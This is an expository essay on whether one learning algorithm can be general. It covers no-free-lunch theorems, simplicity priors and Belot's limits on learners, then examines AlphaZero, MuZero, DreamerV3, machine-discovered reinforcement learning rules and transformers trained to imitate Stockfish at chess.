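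However, that second learner has learned nothing. It succeeds because its designer happened to put in the right answers, and the theorem counts a task as learnable if any such learner exists. The bad task also depends on how many examples the first learner gets, and that learner would not have failed if it had seen all eight combinations. For any limited amount of data, the theorem provides a task that is too hard, but not one task on which the learner keeps failing however much data it sees. A universal learner is supposed to succeed given enough experience, so this version of the theorem does not show that one is impossible.

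### What the average counts

The first two theorems depend on giving all possible tasks equal weight. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this is strange, because it makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one even after 1,000 years of blue skies.

Almost all of the tasks in such an average have no structure. For 1,000 inputs with two possible labels, the chance that a random labelling has a description of 500 bits or fewer is at most 2^(−499), or about 1 in 10^150. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. On a large set of random labels, almost certainly no classifier of limited size fits noticeably better than guessing, even on its training labels. A classifier can only do better if it is large enough to store the labels one by one.

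Chess is at the other extreme. A table recording whether White can force a win from each of the 10^71 or so arrangements of a chessboard would take about 10^71 bits if it followed no pattern. The real table follows from the rules and minimax, so about 100,000 bits are enough to describe it. An average over all possible tables gives practically no weight to chess or anything like it, so it is a very poor guide to whether a general learner can learn chess.

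A table can be simple in Kolmogorov's sense and still be impossible to learn in practice. A good cipher with a 128-bit key, for example, can turn a string of zeros into bits that no practical learner can distinguish from coin flips, although a short program containing the key produces them. The argument from simplicity shows that the theorems give no reason to think chess cannot be learned, but experiments are needed to find out whether it can.

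### A free lunch for simple tasks

Lattimore and Hutter replaced the uniform weighting with Solomonoff's prior, which favours labellings that short programs can produce. They proved that some learner has an expected error below 50% if it has seen all but a fixed number k of the inputs and the whole table is large enough.

Their proof uses a very crude learner. If every label it has seen is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it either always predicts 0 or always predicts 1 on unseen inputs. The error rates of these two policies add up to 100% on any task, so at least one of them has an average error rate of 50% or less over the remaining tasks.

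The gain comes from a single task, the table with 1 everywhere, which keeps a fixed share of the weight however large the table is. Another 2^k − 1 tables have a 1 in every place the learner has seen and a 0 in at least one of the k unseen places. Their combined weight shrinks towards zero as the table grows, because a program needs more and more bits to specify where the 0s are. If the table of ones had 10% of the weight and these other tables had 1% between them, the learner's error rate would be zero on the table of ones, at most 100% on the other tables, and at most 50% on the remaining 89% of the weight. Its expected error would be at most 0.01 + 0.445, or 45.5%.

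Lattimore and Hutter rightly call this result "extremely weak". It refutes the claim that no learner can beat chance on average, but a learner that beats chance only by spotting constant tables is not much use. They also mention that some unequal weightings have a symmetry that still leaves all learners equal.

Lattimore and Hutter's more interesting proposal is a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. They illustrate it with the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. If the examples are the first eight strings, every label is 0, so the simplest labelling is 0 everywhere and the learner gets the other eight wrong. If coin flips decide which strings it sees, it will very probably find the rule. They proved that, given suitably varied examples, this learner does well on every task with enough structure. Like Solomonoff's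 method, it cannot be run on a computer. The result is also limited to classification. They consider search more complicated because a searcher's actions affect what it observes next, as a chess player's do.

### How much structure real data have

A preference for simple tasks is still an assumption about the world, and Lattimore and Hutter defend theirs mainly by appealing to scientific practice. Goldblum and colleagues instead measured real data, using a trained neural network to compress the labels. To send someone the labels for pictures they already have, you could send a compressed copy of the network, followed by the information needed to recover the labels from its predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so labels it predicts confidently and correctly take few bits.

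Without a model, the labels for 50,000 pictures in ten equally common classes take about 166,000 bits to store. If a network gave every correct label a probability of 90%, they would take only about 7,600 bits, so the method would save space as long as the network itself took less than about 158,000 bits. Random labels can almost never be compressed this way, but Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels in most of the data tables they tried could be, often by a wide margin, as could those in two standard collections of labelled pictures.

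They also tested whether networks prefer simple patterns outside the area they were designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. On these they trained convolutional networks, which people designed for photographs and which look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. In these images it means nothing that two pixels are neighbours. The networks nevertheless fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, and Goldblum and colleagues could prove that they would do well on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

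error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length in bits of a self-contained description of the trained network and n is the number of examples. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and a million examples, the error on new data is at most about 6 percentage points higher than on the training data, with 99% confidence. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a very large network can still have a good guarantee if it compresses well.

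Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and the effect was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained networks with random weights gave higher probability to simple continuations.

This sample of tasks is biased because researchers publish datasets only when they expect to find a pattern, but the set of tasks that anyone wants a machine to learn is biased in the same way. I think the more important limitation is that beating chance on many tasks is much easier than beating a specialist on each. A network designed for photographs can learn about flight delays, but other methods may well do it better. These results therefore support the one-algorithm reading a good deal, but the performance reading very little.

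Goldblum and colleagues partly answer this too. A program can choose among specialised learners by holding back some of the data and checking which learner predicts it best. They found that this reduces accuracy only slightly, even with many candidates. By the same formula, with ln 1,000 in place of K·ln 2, a program choosing among 1,000 trained candidates with 10,000 held-back examples would underestimate the winner's error by at most 2.4 percentage points, with 99% confidence. A collection of specialists with a rule for choosing between them is formally a single learner, but somebody still has to supply the specialists, and calling the collection one algorithm makes the one-algorithm reading trivially true.

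### Results without an average

The replies so far all depend on rejecting the uniform average, so they do not apply to the results Belot collected, which use no average. He considers an agent that sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and predicts each digit before seeing it. The agent succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Any method of predicting the digits of an infinite sequence fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on, where success means eventually making no more mistakes. After its last mistake, the method predicts every digit correctly, so the digits up to that point determine the rest. Each finite beginning therefore leads to at most one sequence on which the method makes no further mistakes. One can number the finite beginnings, and therefore the successes, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many infinite sequences to number in this way.

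A more lenient standard allows mistakes for ever, provided that their share tends to zero. Each method then succeeds on a much larger set of sequences, but Belot shows that this set is still *meagre*, a mathematician's term for negligibly small. Meagreness can be defined by a game in which two players take turns adding any finite number of digits to a growing sequence, and the second player tries to keep the infinite result out of a given set. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always works. Here the second player can at least double the sequence's length at every turn, choosing each digit to be the opposite of what the method predicts. After each of these turns, at least half of all the predictions so far have been wrong, so the share of mistakes does not tend to zero.

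Belot proves similar results for agents that forecast probabilities. He also shows that no method is best. In some versions of the problem, every method has an "evil twin" that succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences. In others, for any method, another can learn everything it learns and more. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this last argument about learning machines, and Legg uses the same technique to prove that every simple computable predictor fails on some simple sequence.

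These results are compatible with learners in our world expecting to succeed, because a meagre set can have high probability. If a fair coin produces the sequence, the share of heads tends to one half with probability 1, yet the set of sequences with that property is meagre, because the second player can keep adding very long runs of heads. A method could therefore be practically certain to succeed in the world it is in and still succeed on only a meagre set of sequences. Because Belot avoids choosing probabilities for different worlds, his results give no information about which worlds are likely.

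His most relevant result is about computable methods applied to computable sequences. Failures are again more common than successes, in a technical sense that roughly means a computer program could play the second player's part. No program can learn every computable sequence, so a universal learner in the strict sense cannot be a program. Solomonoff's method avoids this result only because no computer can run it.

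Putnam's construction places a real limit on universal learning, but it has little bearing on chess. It defeats a learner with a sequence designed around that learner. The short procedure Legg described, which follows the first program that fits the data, fails only on sequences that take impractically long to compute. So one program could well learn chess, French and everything else people care about without being universal.

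### Self-play and the champion

Wolpert and Macready found that their search theorem does not apply to self-play when its purpose is to produce a champion. In their model, strategies play training games against each other, the designer chooses one of them as champion, and the champion then meets an opponent outside the designer's control. A strategy here is a complete plan for the whole game, like a chess program. If f(x, y) is the payoff when the champion uses strategy x and the opponent uses y, the value of x is its payoff in the worst case:

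g(x) = min over y of f(x, y).

This value depends on games that may never have occurred in training, so it breaks the condition that success depends only on the values the search has found.

In a small example, the champion has two strategies, the opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is either ½ or 1. There are 2^4 = 16 possible games, all equally likely. A strategy is worth 1 only if both replies give a payoff of 1, which has probability ¼, so a strategy chosen without training is worth ¼·1 + ¾·½ = 5/8 on average. Now suppose there is time for two training games.

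One method tries both replies to strategy 1. With probability ¼, strategy 1 earns 1 against both replies, and the method chooses it. Otherwise strategy 1 is worth only ½, so the method chooses strategy 2, which is worth 5/8 on average. The method's expected result is ¼·1 + ¾·5/8 = 23/32.

The other method tries one reply to each strategy. With probability ¾ it finds at least one payoff of 1 and chooses a strategy with that payoff, which is worth ¾ on average because its second reply is still unknown. Otherwise both strategies have given ½, so neither is worth more than ½. The method's expected result is ¾·¾ + ¼·½ = 22/32.

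The first method is better even though every possible game has the same weight. Wolpert and Macready proved this for larger cases, with payoffs between 0 and 1. For ten strategies, ten replies and ten training games, their formulas give about 0.123 for testing one strategy thoroughly, 0.100 for testing each strategy once, and 0.091 for no testing. The thorough method did at least as well as testing each strategy once in more than 60% of games.

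The advantage exists because one good reply is enough to rule out a strategy. If one strategy is known to earn at least 0.4 against any reply, and another has already earned only 0.3 against some reply, the second needs no further testing. Chess programs save time similarly during a minimax search, when they abandon a move as soon as they find a strong enough answer to it. This works in any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, so a programmer can build it in without knowing anything about chess.

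A chess program that trains against itself in order to beat all comers fits this model, so the search theorem does not show that all ways of training it are equally good. However, the model does not explain why self-play works so well. It treats strategies as unrelated, and chess has so many complete strategies that nobody could try every reply to even one of them. A real program has to generalise from the positions it has seen to similar ones. It can do so only because chess has structure, so the simplicity of the task is again the main reason learning succeeds.

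### LeCun, Hassabis and Magnus Carlsen

The theorems also came up in the December 2025 dispute between LeCun and Hassabis. LeCun had called the generality of human intelligence an illusion. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) developed this position two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

Both sides accept the no-free-lunch theorem. According to The Decoder, it was the reason Hassabis granted that a finite system has to specialise somewhat. Goldfeder and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, rejecting as infeasible any definition of general intelligence that covers every computable task, because no single learning method works best on every problem. They also argue that a system that uses a finite amount of energy on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, since each task's share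 approaches zero.

This argument does not follow from the theorem. In the endgame table, a learner with unlimited energy, memory and time would still average 50%, because it would have no information about the unseen cases. The theorem applies equally to specialists, which also average 50% over all tasks. A specialist does better on its own task only if its built-in assumptions happen to fit that task, and the theorem does not rule out a general learner whose assumptions fit a great many tasks.

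The argument from energy must be judged on its own, and it has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that tasks share nothing. Suppose ten tasks each require 100 units of training, 90 of which go on something they have in common, such as learning to read. Learning them separately takes 1,000 units, and learning them together takes 190. Second, although a specialist with all 190 units for one task might still do better at it, the size of the gap depends on how much the extra training helps.

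The other weakness is that a general learner does not need to learn everything at once. A general-purpose computer uses electricity only for the programs it runs, and a learner likewise needs to spend energy only on the tasks it meets. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves distinguish between systems that can do a task and systems that can learn to do it. Their argument is convincing against a finite system that already does everything well, which hardly anyone proposes, but not against one that could learn any task it was given.

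A general learner has to divide its prior belief among the kinds of task it might face. If it gives a million kinds equal weight, it needs about 20 bits of evidence to identify the right one, since 2^20 is about a million. A specialist knows this from the start. The extra data needed is small, but generality can require enormously more computation, as AIXItl and Levin search show. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument here. They note that many planning problems are intractable in the worst case, so a system that restricts the situations it has to handle can avoid much of the work. They also cite "negative transfer", where training a network on several tasks makes it worse at some of them. This is evidence about network capacity, and the result could differ with larger networks or more closely related tasks.

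Hassabis's claim that brains could in principle learn anything computable rests on a different idea, that brains and large AI models are approximately *Turing machines*, idealised computers that can run any program. But a universal learner must also find the right program from experience. A person with unlimited paper and patience could work through Stockfish's code by hand and play exactly its moves without having learned any chess. Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is false of every computable learner, because Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that the learner will never master. The claim is defensible if it excludes sequences that are impractically hard to compute, but even then a Turing machine needs a good learning procedure.

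Goldfeder and colleagues reply that, even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. That is true. A table giving an arbitrary yes or no for every combination of answers to 60 yes-or-no questions would take 2^60 bits, or about 10^18, which is probably more than a brain can store. But nearly all such tables are patternless and of no use to anyone, so counting them against human generality repeats the mistake of averaging over all functions with equal weight.

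The two sides also disagree about Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he isn't "actually any good at chess", since ordinary computers play far better. They see him as the limit of what human adaptation can achieve. Hassabis concedes that Carlsen's play isn't strictly optimal, because his memory and his time for each move are finite. But Hassabis finds it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering can play so well, and that people invented chess at all.

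The two sides agree on the facts, but one compares Carlsen with a chess engine and the other compares him with what his evolutionary history might lead one to expect. LeCun says human players are weak because they cannot explore the tree of possible moves quickly enough or hold enough of it in memory. A learner with these computational limits could still be very general. Chess played no part in human evolution, so Carlsen's ability to learn it at all is some evidence of generality, although the game may draw on abilities that evolved for other purposes.

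The alternative that Goldfeder and colleagues propose is close to Hassabis's position, despite the tone of the dispute. "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they cannot. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They object to calling it general and do not expect a single architecture to achieve it, but a system that can learn any useful task and then specialise in it is nearly what the one-algorithm reading describes. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. This is advice about trained systems, and the same learning algorithm could have produced both.

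## One learning algorithm trained anew on each game

AlphaZero is the best-known test of whether one learning algorithm can produce different skills. DeepMind took a method it had designed for Go, removed the parts that relied on Go's symmetries, and ran it separately on chess, shogi and Go. Later programs used less built-in knowledge or covered a much wider range of tasks, and researchers have also used machines to find the learning rule itself. These experiments support the one-algorithm reading fairly strongly.

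### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move, along with a value v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). The search uses these outputs to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to bring its outputs closer to what the search found.

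During training, the search runs 800 simulations for each move. A simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not examined before. At each step it picks the move a with the highest score:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of move a in earlier simulations, P(a) is the probability the network gives it, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and N is the total for all moves. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with N, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which describes a later program that kept AlphaZero's search settings for board games. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability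 but which the search has rarely tried. At the end of each simulation, the network evaluates the new position and the program updates the averages for the moves that led to it.

Suppose White has three legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%, with v = 0.1 for the position. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times, and their average values are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win). Their scores are

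A: 0.50 + 1.25 · 0.6 · 10/61 = 0.62
B: 0.60 + 1.25 · 0.3 · 10/31 = 0.72
C: 0.45 + 1.25 · 0.1 · 10/11 = 0.56

so the next simulation tries B. If the averages stayed the same, the 800 simulations would end up divided into about 184 for A, 595 for B and 21 for C. The search therefore recommends the moves in the proportions 23%, 74% and 3%, and has overruled the network's preference for A.

The program chooses its move at random in these proportions, so it will probably play B. Say the game goes on and White eventually wins, which makes the result z = +1. The position is now a training example. The network should have given the three moves 23%, 74% and 3%, and it should have predicted +1 instead of 0.1. Training reduces the quantity

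(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · ln p(a) + a small penalty for large weights,

where π(a) is the search's proportion for a move and p(a) is the network's probability. In the example, the first term is 0.9² = 0.81. The second is 1.08, and would fall to 0.67 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. The next time a similar position comes up after this training, B starts with a higher probability, so the search can spend more of its 800 simulations on what happens after B.

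Each training step does this for 4,096 positions, and AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on each game. At first, the network's outputs are random, and the only reliable information comes from the ends of games, where the rules determine the result. Knowledge then spreads backwards to earlier positions, as it did in NeuroChess. The search speeds this up considerably because it provides a separate training target for every position, whereas a game has only one result.

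### The matches of 2017 and 2018

The developers tested AlphaZero against Stockfish in chess, Elmo (the 2017 computer champion) in shogi, and their earlier program AlphaGo Zero in Go. They published preliminary results in December 2017 and the final ones a year later.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 match, 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
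| 2018 match | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |
| Self-play games (2017) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time (2017) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time (2018) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, generated the training games, while 64 newer ones trained the network. The full run lasted nine hours, so generating the games would have taken more than five years on one chip. AlphaZero played 44 million games in that run, which would take a person about 5,000 years of continuous play at an hour per game.

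Chess players criticised the conditions of the 2017 match. chess24 listed three complaints: Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions, it ran on an unusual number of processor cores, and a fixed minute per move prevented it from managing its own time. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest", as *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* reports, and objected that Stockfish needed an opening book to play its best. He thought a book would have changed the margin but not the winner.

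The 2018 match resolved most of this. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish over 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as in the computer chess championship it had won. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games with White. But AlphaZero chose its opening moves partly at random in that match to avoid repeating games. This caused some of its losses, so the book may not explain all of those wins.

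Nakamura was probably right about the margin. AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish in 2017, a lead of 100 Elo points, but only about 57%, or 52 points, in the main match of 2018. Better conditions for Stockfish may explain much of the difference, although longer thinking times also tend to produce more draws.

The objection that the two programs ran on different hardware is harder to answer, because AlphaZero used four TPUs as well as 44 ordinary cores, and Stockfish could not have used TPUs. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions, so hardware alone probably didn't decide the match. This doesn't show how the two would compare at equal cost, and Stockfish's developers later adopted neural networks themselves. The exact margin hardly matters for the one-algorithm reading, because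 even a narrow loss to Stockfish would have shown that the method could learn chess extremely well.

### What people still supplied for each game

The case for one algorithm depends more on how much people had to change between games. The network's design, the search and nearly all settings were the same for all three. These parts differed:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | exact simulator | exact simulator | exact simulator |
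| Position as input | 119 grids of 8 × 8 | 362 grids of 9 × 9 | 17 grids of 19 × 19 |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Exploration noise setting | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The simulator computed the position after each move, whether the game had ended and who had won. Each input grid records one simple fact for every square, such as where the player's own knights stand. Chess needs fourteen grids per position, twelve for the pieces and two for repeated positions. The network receives these for the last eight positions, 112 grids in all, plus seven for the player's colour, the move count, castling rights and progress towards a draw by the fifty-move rule. The developers added exploration noise, a random change to the network's move probabilities that makes the program try unlikely moves, and scaled it to the typical number of legal moves. They also set a maximum length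 for games and, in the final version, reduced the size of the training steps on schedules that differed between games.

Almost all of this comes from the rulebook. By contrast, NeuroChess needed 175 features that people had designed using their knowledge of good chess, and Stockfish used rules about pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety. Nobody told AlphaZero that a queen is worth more than a knight, yet it came to play the twelve most popular human openings frequently in its training games. The exact encoding does not seem to have mattered much. When the developers replaced the structured list of chess and shogi moves with a plain one, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

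The network's design is a more important piece of built-in knowledge. It is a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns everywhere on the board. That suits Go, where the rules are the same at every point and depend on neighbouring stones. It suits chess less well, because a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the board in one move. The success at chess is therefore better evidence of generality than the success at Go.

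Go provides a rough measure of how generality affected playing strength. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that a Go position can be rotated and reflected to get eight training examples from each one. AlphaZero did not, because the same algorithm also had to learn chess, which has no such symmetries, but it still won 61% of games against an AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps.

All three games have two players, no hidden information, a clear result and rules that a computer can simulate with very little computation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that one algorithm can learn games of this kind, but it provides little evidence about other tasks. It also doesn't show that skill at one game helps with another. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) called the program "a single system" that taught itself three games, but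 it used a separate network for each game. The chess network could not have taken a shogi position as input, because the grids differ in size and number. They also acknowledged that AI systems often fail when somebody slightly modifies their task.

### MuZero: learning what the rules do

During its search, AlphaZero used the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. Its successor MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2019, replaced all three uses of the rules with a learned model.

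The model has three parts. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and outputs the next hidden state and any reward. The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. To look five moves ahead, the search applies the second part five times without using the rules of the game. A hidden state need not resemble a board or contain enough information to reconstruct one, because the model is trained only to predict moves, values and rewards accurately.

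MuZero equalled AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also compared the learned model with a perfect simulator in Go. The model performed as well as the simulator even when searches ran for ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training.

"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" describes MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules, which is true of the search but not of the whole set-up. A simulator still ran the games and decided who had won, and it gave MuZero a list of the legal moves at the start of every search. MuZero had no such list inside the search, but the network soon learned not to predict illegal moves because they never occurred in its training games. People also still designed the input, and for chess they extended the record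 of past positions from 8 to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly.

For the one-algorithm reading, MuZero's results on video games matter more than its results on board games. The researchers trained it on 57 Atari 2600 games, in which it received the screen as an image and could score points throughout play. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat R2D2, the best previous program, in 42 of the games. Planning mattered less than in Go. Running more than about 100 simulations per move brought no further improvement, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

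MuZero's settings differed slightly between board games and Atari. It used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, discounted later rewards only in Atari, and measured errors in its value predictions differently. These changes are modest for such different tasks, but people made them, and a new kind of task might have needed others.

### DreamerV3: one configuration for 150 tasks

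Reinforcement learning programs often fail on a new kind of task until an expert has adjusted their settings. If that is always necessary, part of the skill comes from the expert. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the settings of their algorithm, DreamerV3, the same for more than 150 tasks in eight groups. These included Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and the video game *Minecraft*.

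Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts what will happen. It uses the model to generate sequences of 16 steps, and on these it trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward will follow. When the program acts in the real task, it takes an action from the first network, without the search that MuZero uses.

Much of the work went into coping with differences between tasks. For example, one game may award a single point where another awards 1,000, and a network that has to predict both can become unstable. DreamerV3 compresses such numbers with the function

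symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to a tenfold one. Other techniques adjust how strongly the program explores and how much detail its model tries to capture. When Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time, each turned out to be essential for some tasks and irrelevant for others. This suggests that much of an algorithm's generality comes from many small protections against particular kinds of failure, rather than from one principle.

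DreamerV3 matched or exceeded specialised algorithms on nearly all the benchmarks. It scored higher than MuZero on Atari with the same amount of experience and much less computation. On the maze tasks it outperformed two earlier programs that had ten times as much experience. EfficientZero scored higher on a version of Atari that allows only two hours of play, but its different set-up makes the comparison difficult.

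*Minecraft* was the hardest test. To get a diamond, a player has to find or make a sequence of twelve items in a world that is different every time, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Earlier programs had needed recordings of human play or a specially designed series of lessons. All ten DreamerV3 agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time, and each trained for nine days on a single graphics processor. The researchers made the task somewhat easier by letting agents break blocks faster than usual and craft items with single commands.

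The "fixed settings" also had an exception, since the number of times the program trained on each piece of experience varied with how much experience a benchmark allowed. That choice has more to do with limiting computation than with the nature of the task, so it does not weaken the result much. Hafner and colleagues trained a new agent for every task and left learning a single model across different domains to future work.

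DreamerV3 played no board games, and a program that acts without searching would probably struggle to match AlphaZero at chess. Of the three programs, only MuZero learned both chess and something very different. The best evidence for breadth therefore comes from a different algorithm than the best evidence for chess. Both algorithms, though, use neural networks that learn from an agent's own experience to predict rewards and choose actions.

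### Learning rules that machines discover

In all these programs, people designed the rule that turns experience into changes in the network. A machine can also learn such a rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes one found by training agents on very simple environments. The rule then worked reasonably well on Atari games, which are much more complex. Five years later, DeepMind applied the same idea on a far larger scale in a project called DiscoRL.

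A second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the hand-written rule. It receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. At first its weights are random, so agents that follow it learn nothing useful. The discovery process trains many agents at once, each in its own game, and measures how much reward they earn after following the rule for a while. It then calculates how small changes to the meta-network's weights would have affected those rewards, adjusts the weights to increase them, and repeats. The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody has specified. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these came to anticipate large rewards and other upcoming events. After discovery, the meta-network stays fixed, and new agents can use it to learn new tasks from scratch.

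The first rule, Disco57, came from the 57 Atari games. The researchers tested it on two unfamiliar sets of tasks, ProcGen, which has 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, which has 30 three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the discovery process and produced a second rule, Disco103. For Disco103, only Crafter (a simple survival game), NetHack (a complicated dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) were unfamiliar. The rules did well on the new tasks, in some cases better than the best algorithms designed by people, and discovery with more varied games produced a stronger rule.

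This shows that a discovered rule can be general, but not that it is more general than a designed one. Two studies from 2026 compare Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed algorithm from the early 2010s that estimates the future reward of each action. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found that which algorithm scored higher depended on the task. In a game of catching a ball that never stops, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, but in a tracking task DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 0.73.

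Luo also tested how well each algorithm recovered when the controls of a catching game suddenly swapped direction. At first Disco103 seemed to adapt much better than DQN. But both agents store past experience and keep training on it, and their stores were different sizes. When Luo made the sizes equal, DQN recovered slightly better. Disco103's apparent advantage came largely from a difference in how long each agent kept learning from outdated experience, not from a better learning rule.

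*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared DQN and Disco103 on six games, using small networks and four million steps of training. DQN had the higher average score on four games and Disco103 on two. Four were Atari games that had also been used to discover Disco103, though with images as input instead of the console's memory contents. The other two, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a jointed pendulum, appear to have been new to Disco103, and DQN scored higher on both. However, Disco103 was discovered with larger networks and much longer training, so these conditions may not have suited it.

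Gaspard's main experiment was to discover a rule without any games that people had designed. It used 16 artificial games in which randomly generated neural networks determined what happened and what earned a reward, an idea similar to Grau-Moya and colleagues' training on random programs. Agents using the resulting rule did better than agents using the untrained meta-network on all 26 test games, but they scored below DQN on the six that people had designed. Discovery took about 616 hours of graphics processor time. DeepMind used far more computation to find Disco103, running 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, so a larger experiment might well produce a better rule.

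*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) takes another approach, using language models to write and revise the learning rules. It keeps the agent's network and the method of adjusting its weights the same for every candidate rule, so that any difference in performance comes from the rule, which is a useful precaution given Luo's result.

A discovered rule gets its inductive bias from the games used to find it. Designed rules have a similar bias, since people chose them partly for their results on Atari and similar benchmarks. A rule's generality therefore probably depends more on how varied the tasks used to develop it were than on whether it was discovered or designed. Disco103 carries only a way of learning from one game to another. An agent that uses it on Sokoban starts with no knowledge of Sokoban and doesn't benefit from what other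 agents learned about playing Atari.

The games used to develop Disco103 also differ from chess self-play in that each has only one learning agent. In self-play, the opponent changes whenever the learner does. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in cooperative tasks, where every update to one agent changes what its partner experiences and so what the partner learns. Success on Atari and ProcGen is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent using the rule would learn chess.

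## Training language models on chess: what they learn and what carries over

A single trained language model can write programs, do algebra and answer questions about law, whereas AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3 needed a new network for each task. Language models are therefore better candidates for one system with many skills. Several groups have trained them on chess to see how well they learn it and whether the training helps with anything else. They can learn chess very well if a chess engine supplies the answers they train on. There is much less evidence that the skill carries over to other subjects, and the largest gain so far probably came more from practice in writing out arguments than from chess.

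### A transformer that imitates Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a *transformer*, the type of network that language models use, only on chess. They downloaded 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and extracted about 530 million positions. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, estimating how likely the move was to win. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

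Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues turned this number, c, into a percentage:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·c))

An extra pawn gives 59%, and an extra queen, worth about nine pawns, gives 96%. The network received a position and a move as text and learned to predict which of 128 equal intervals the percentage fell into. To play a game, it rates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest expected percentage. It never examines the opponent's replies, although the estimates it learned from came from a search through many of them.

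The largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. First, people resign hopeless positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. Second, people and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Third, programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than people do.

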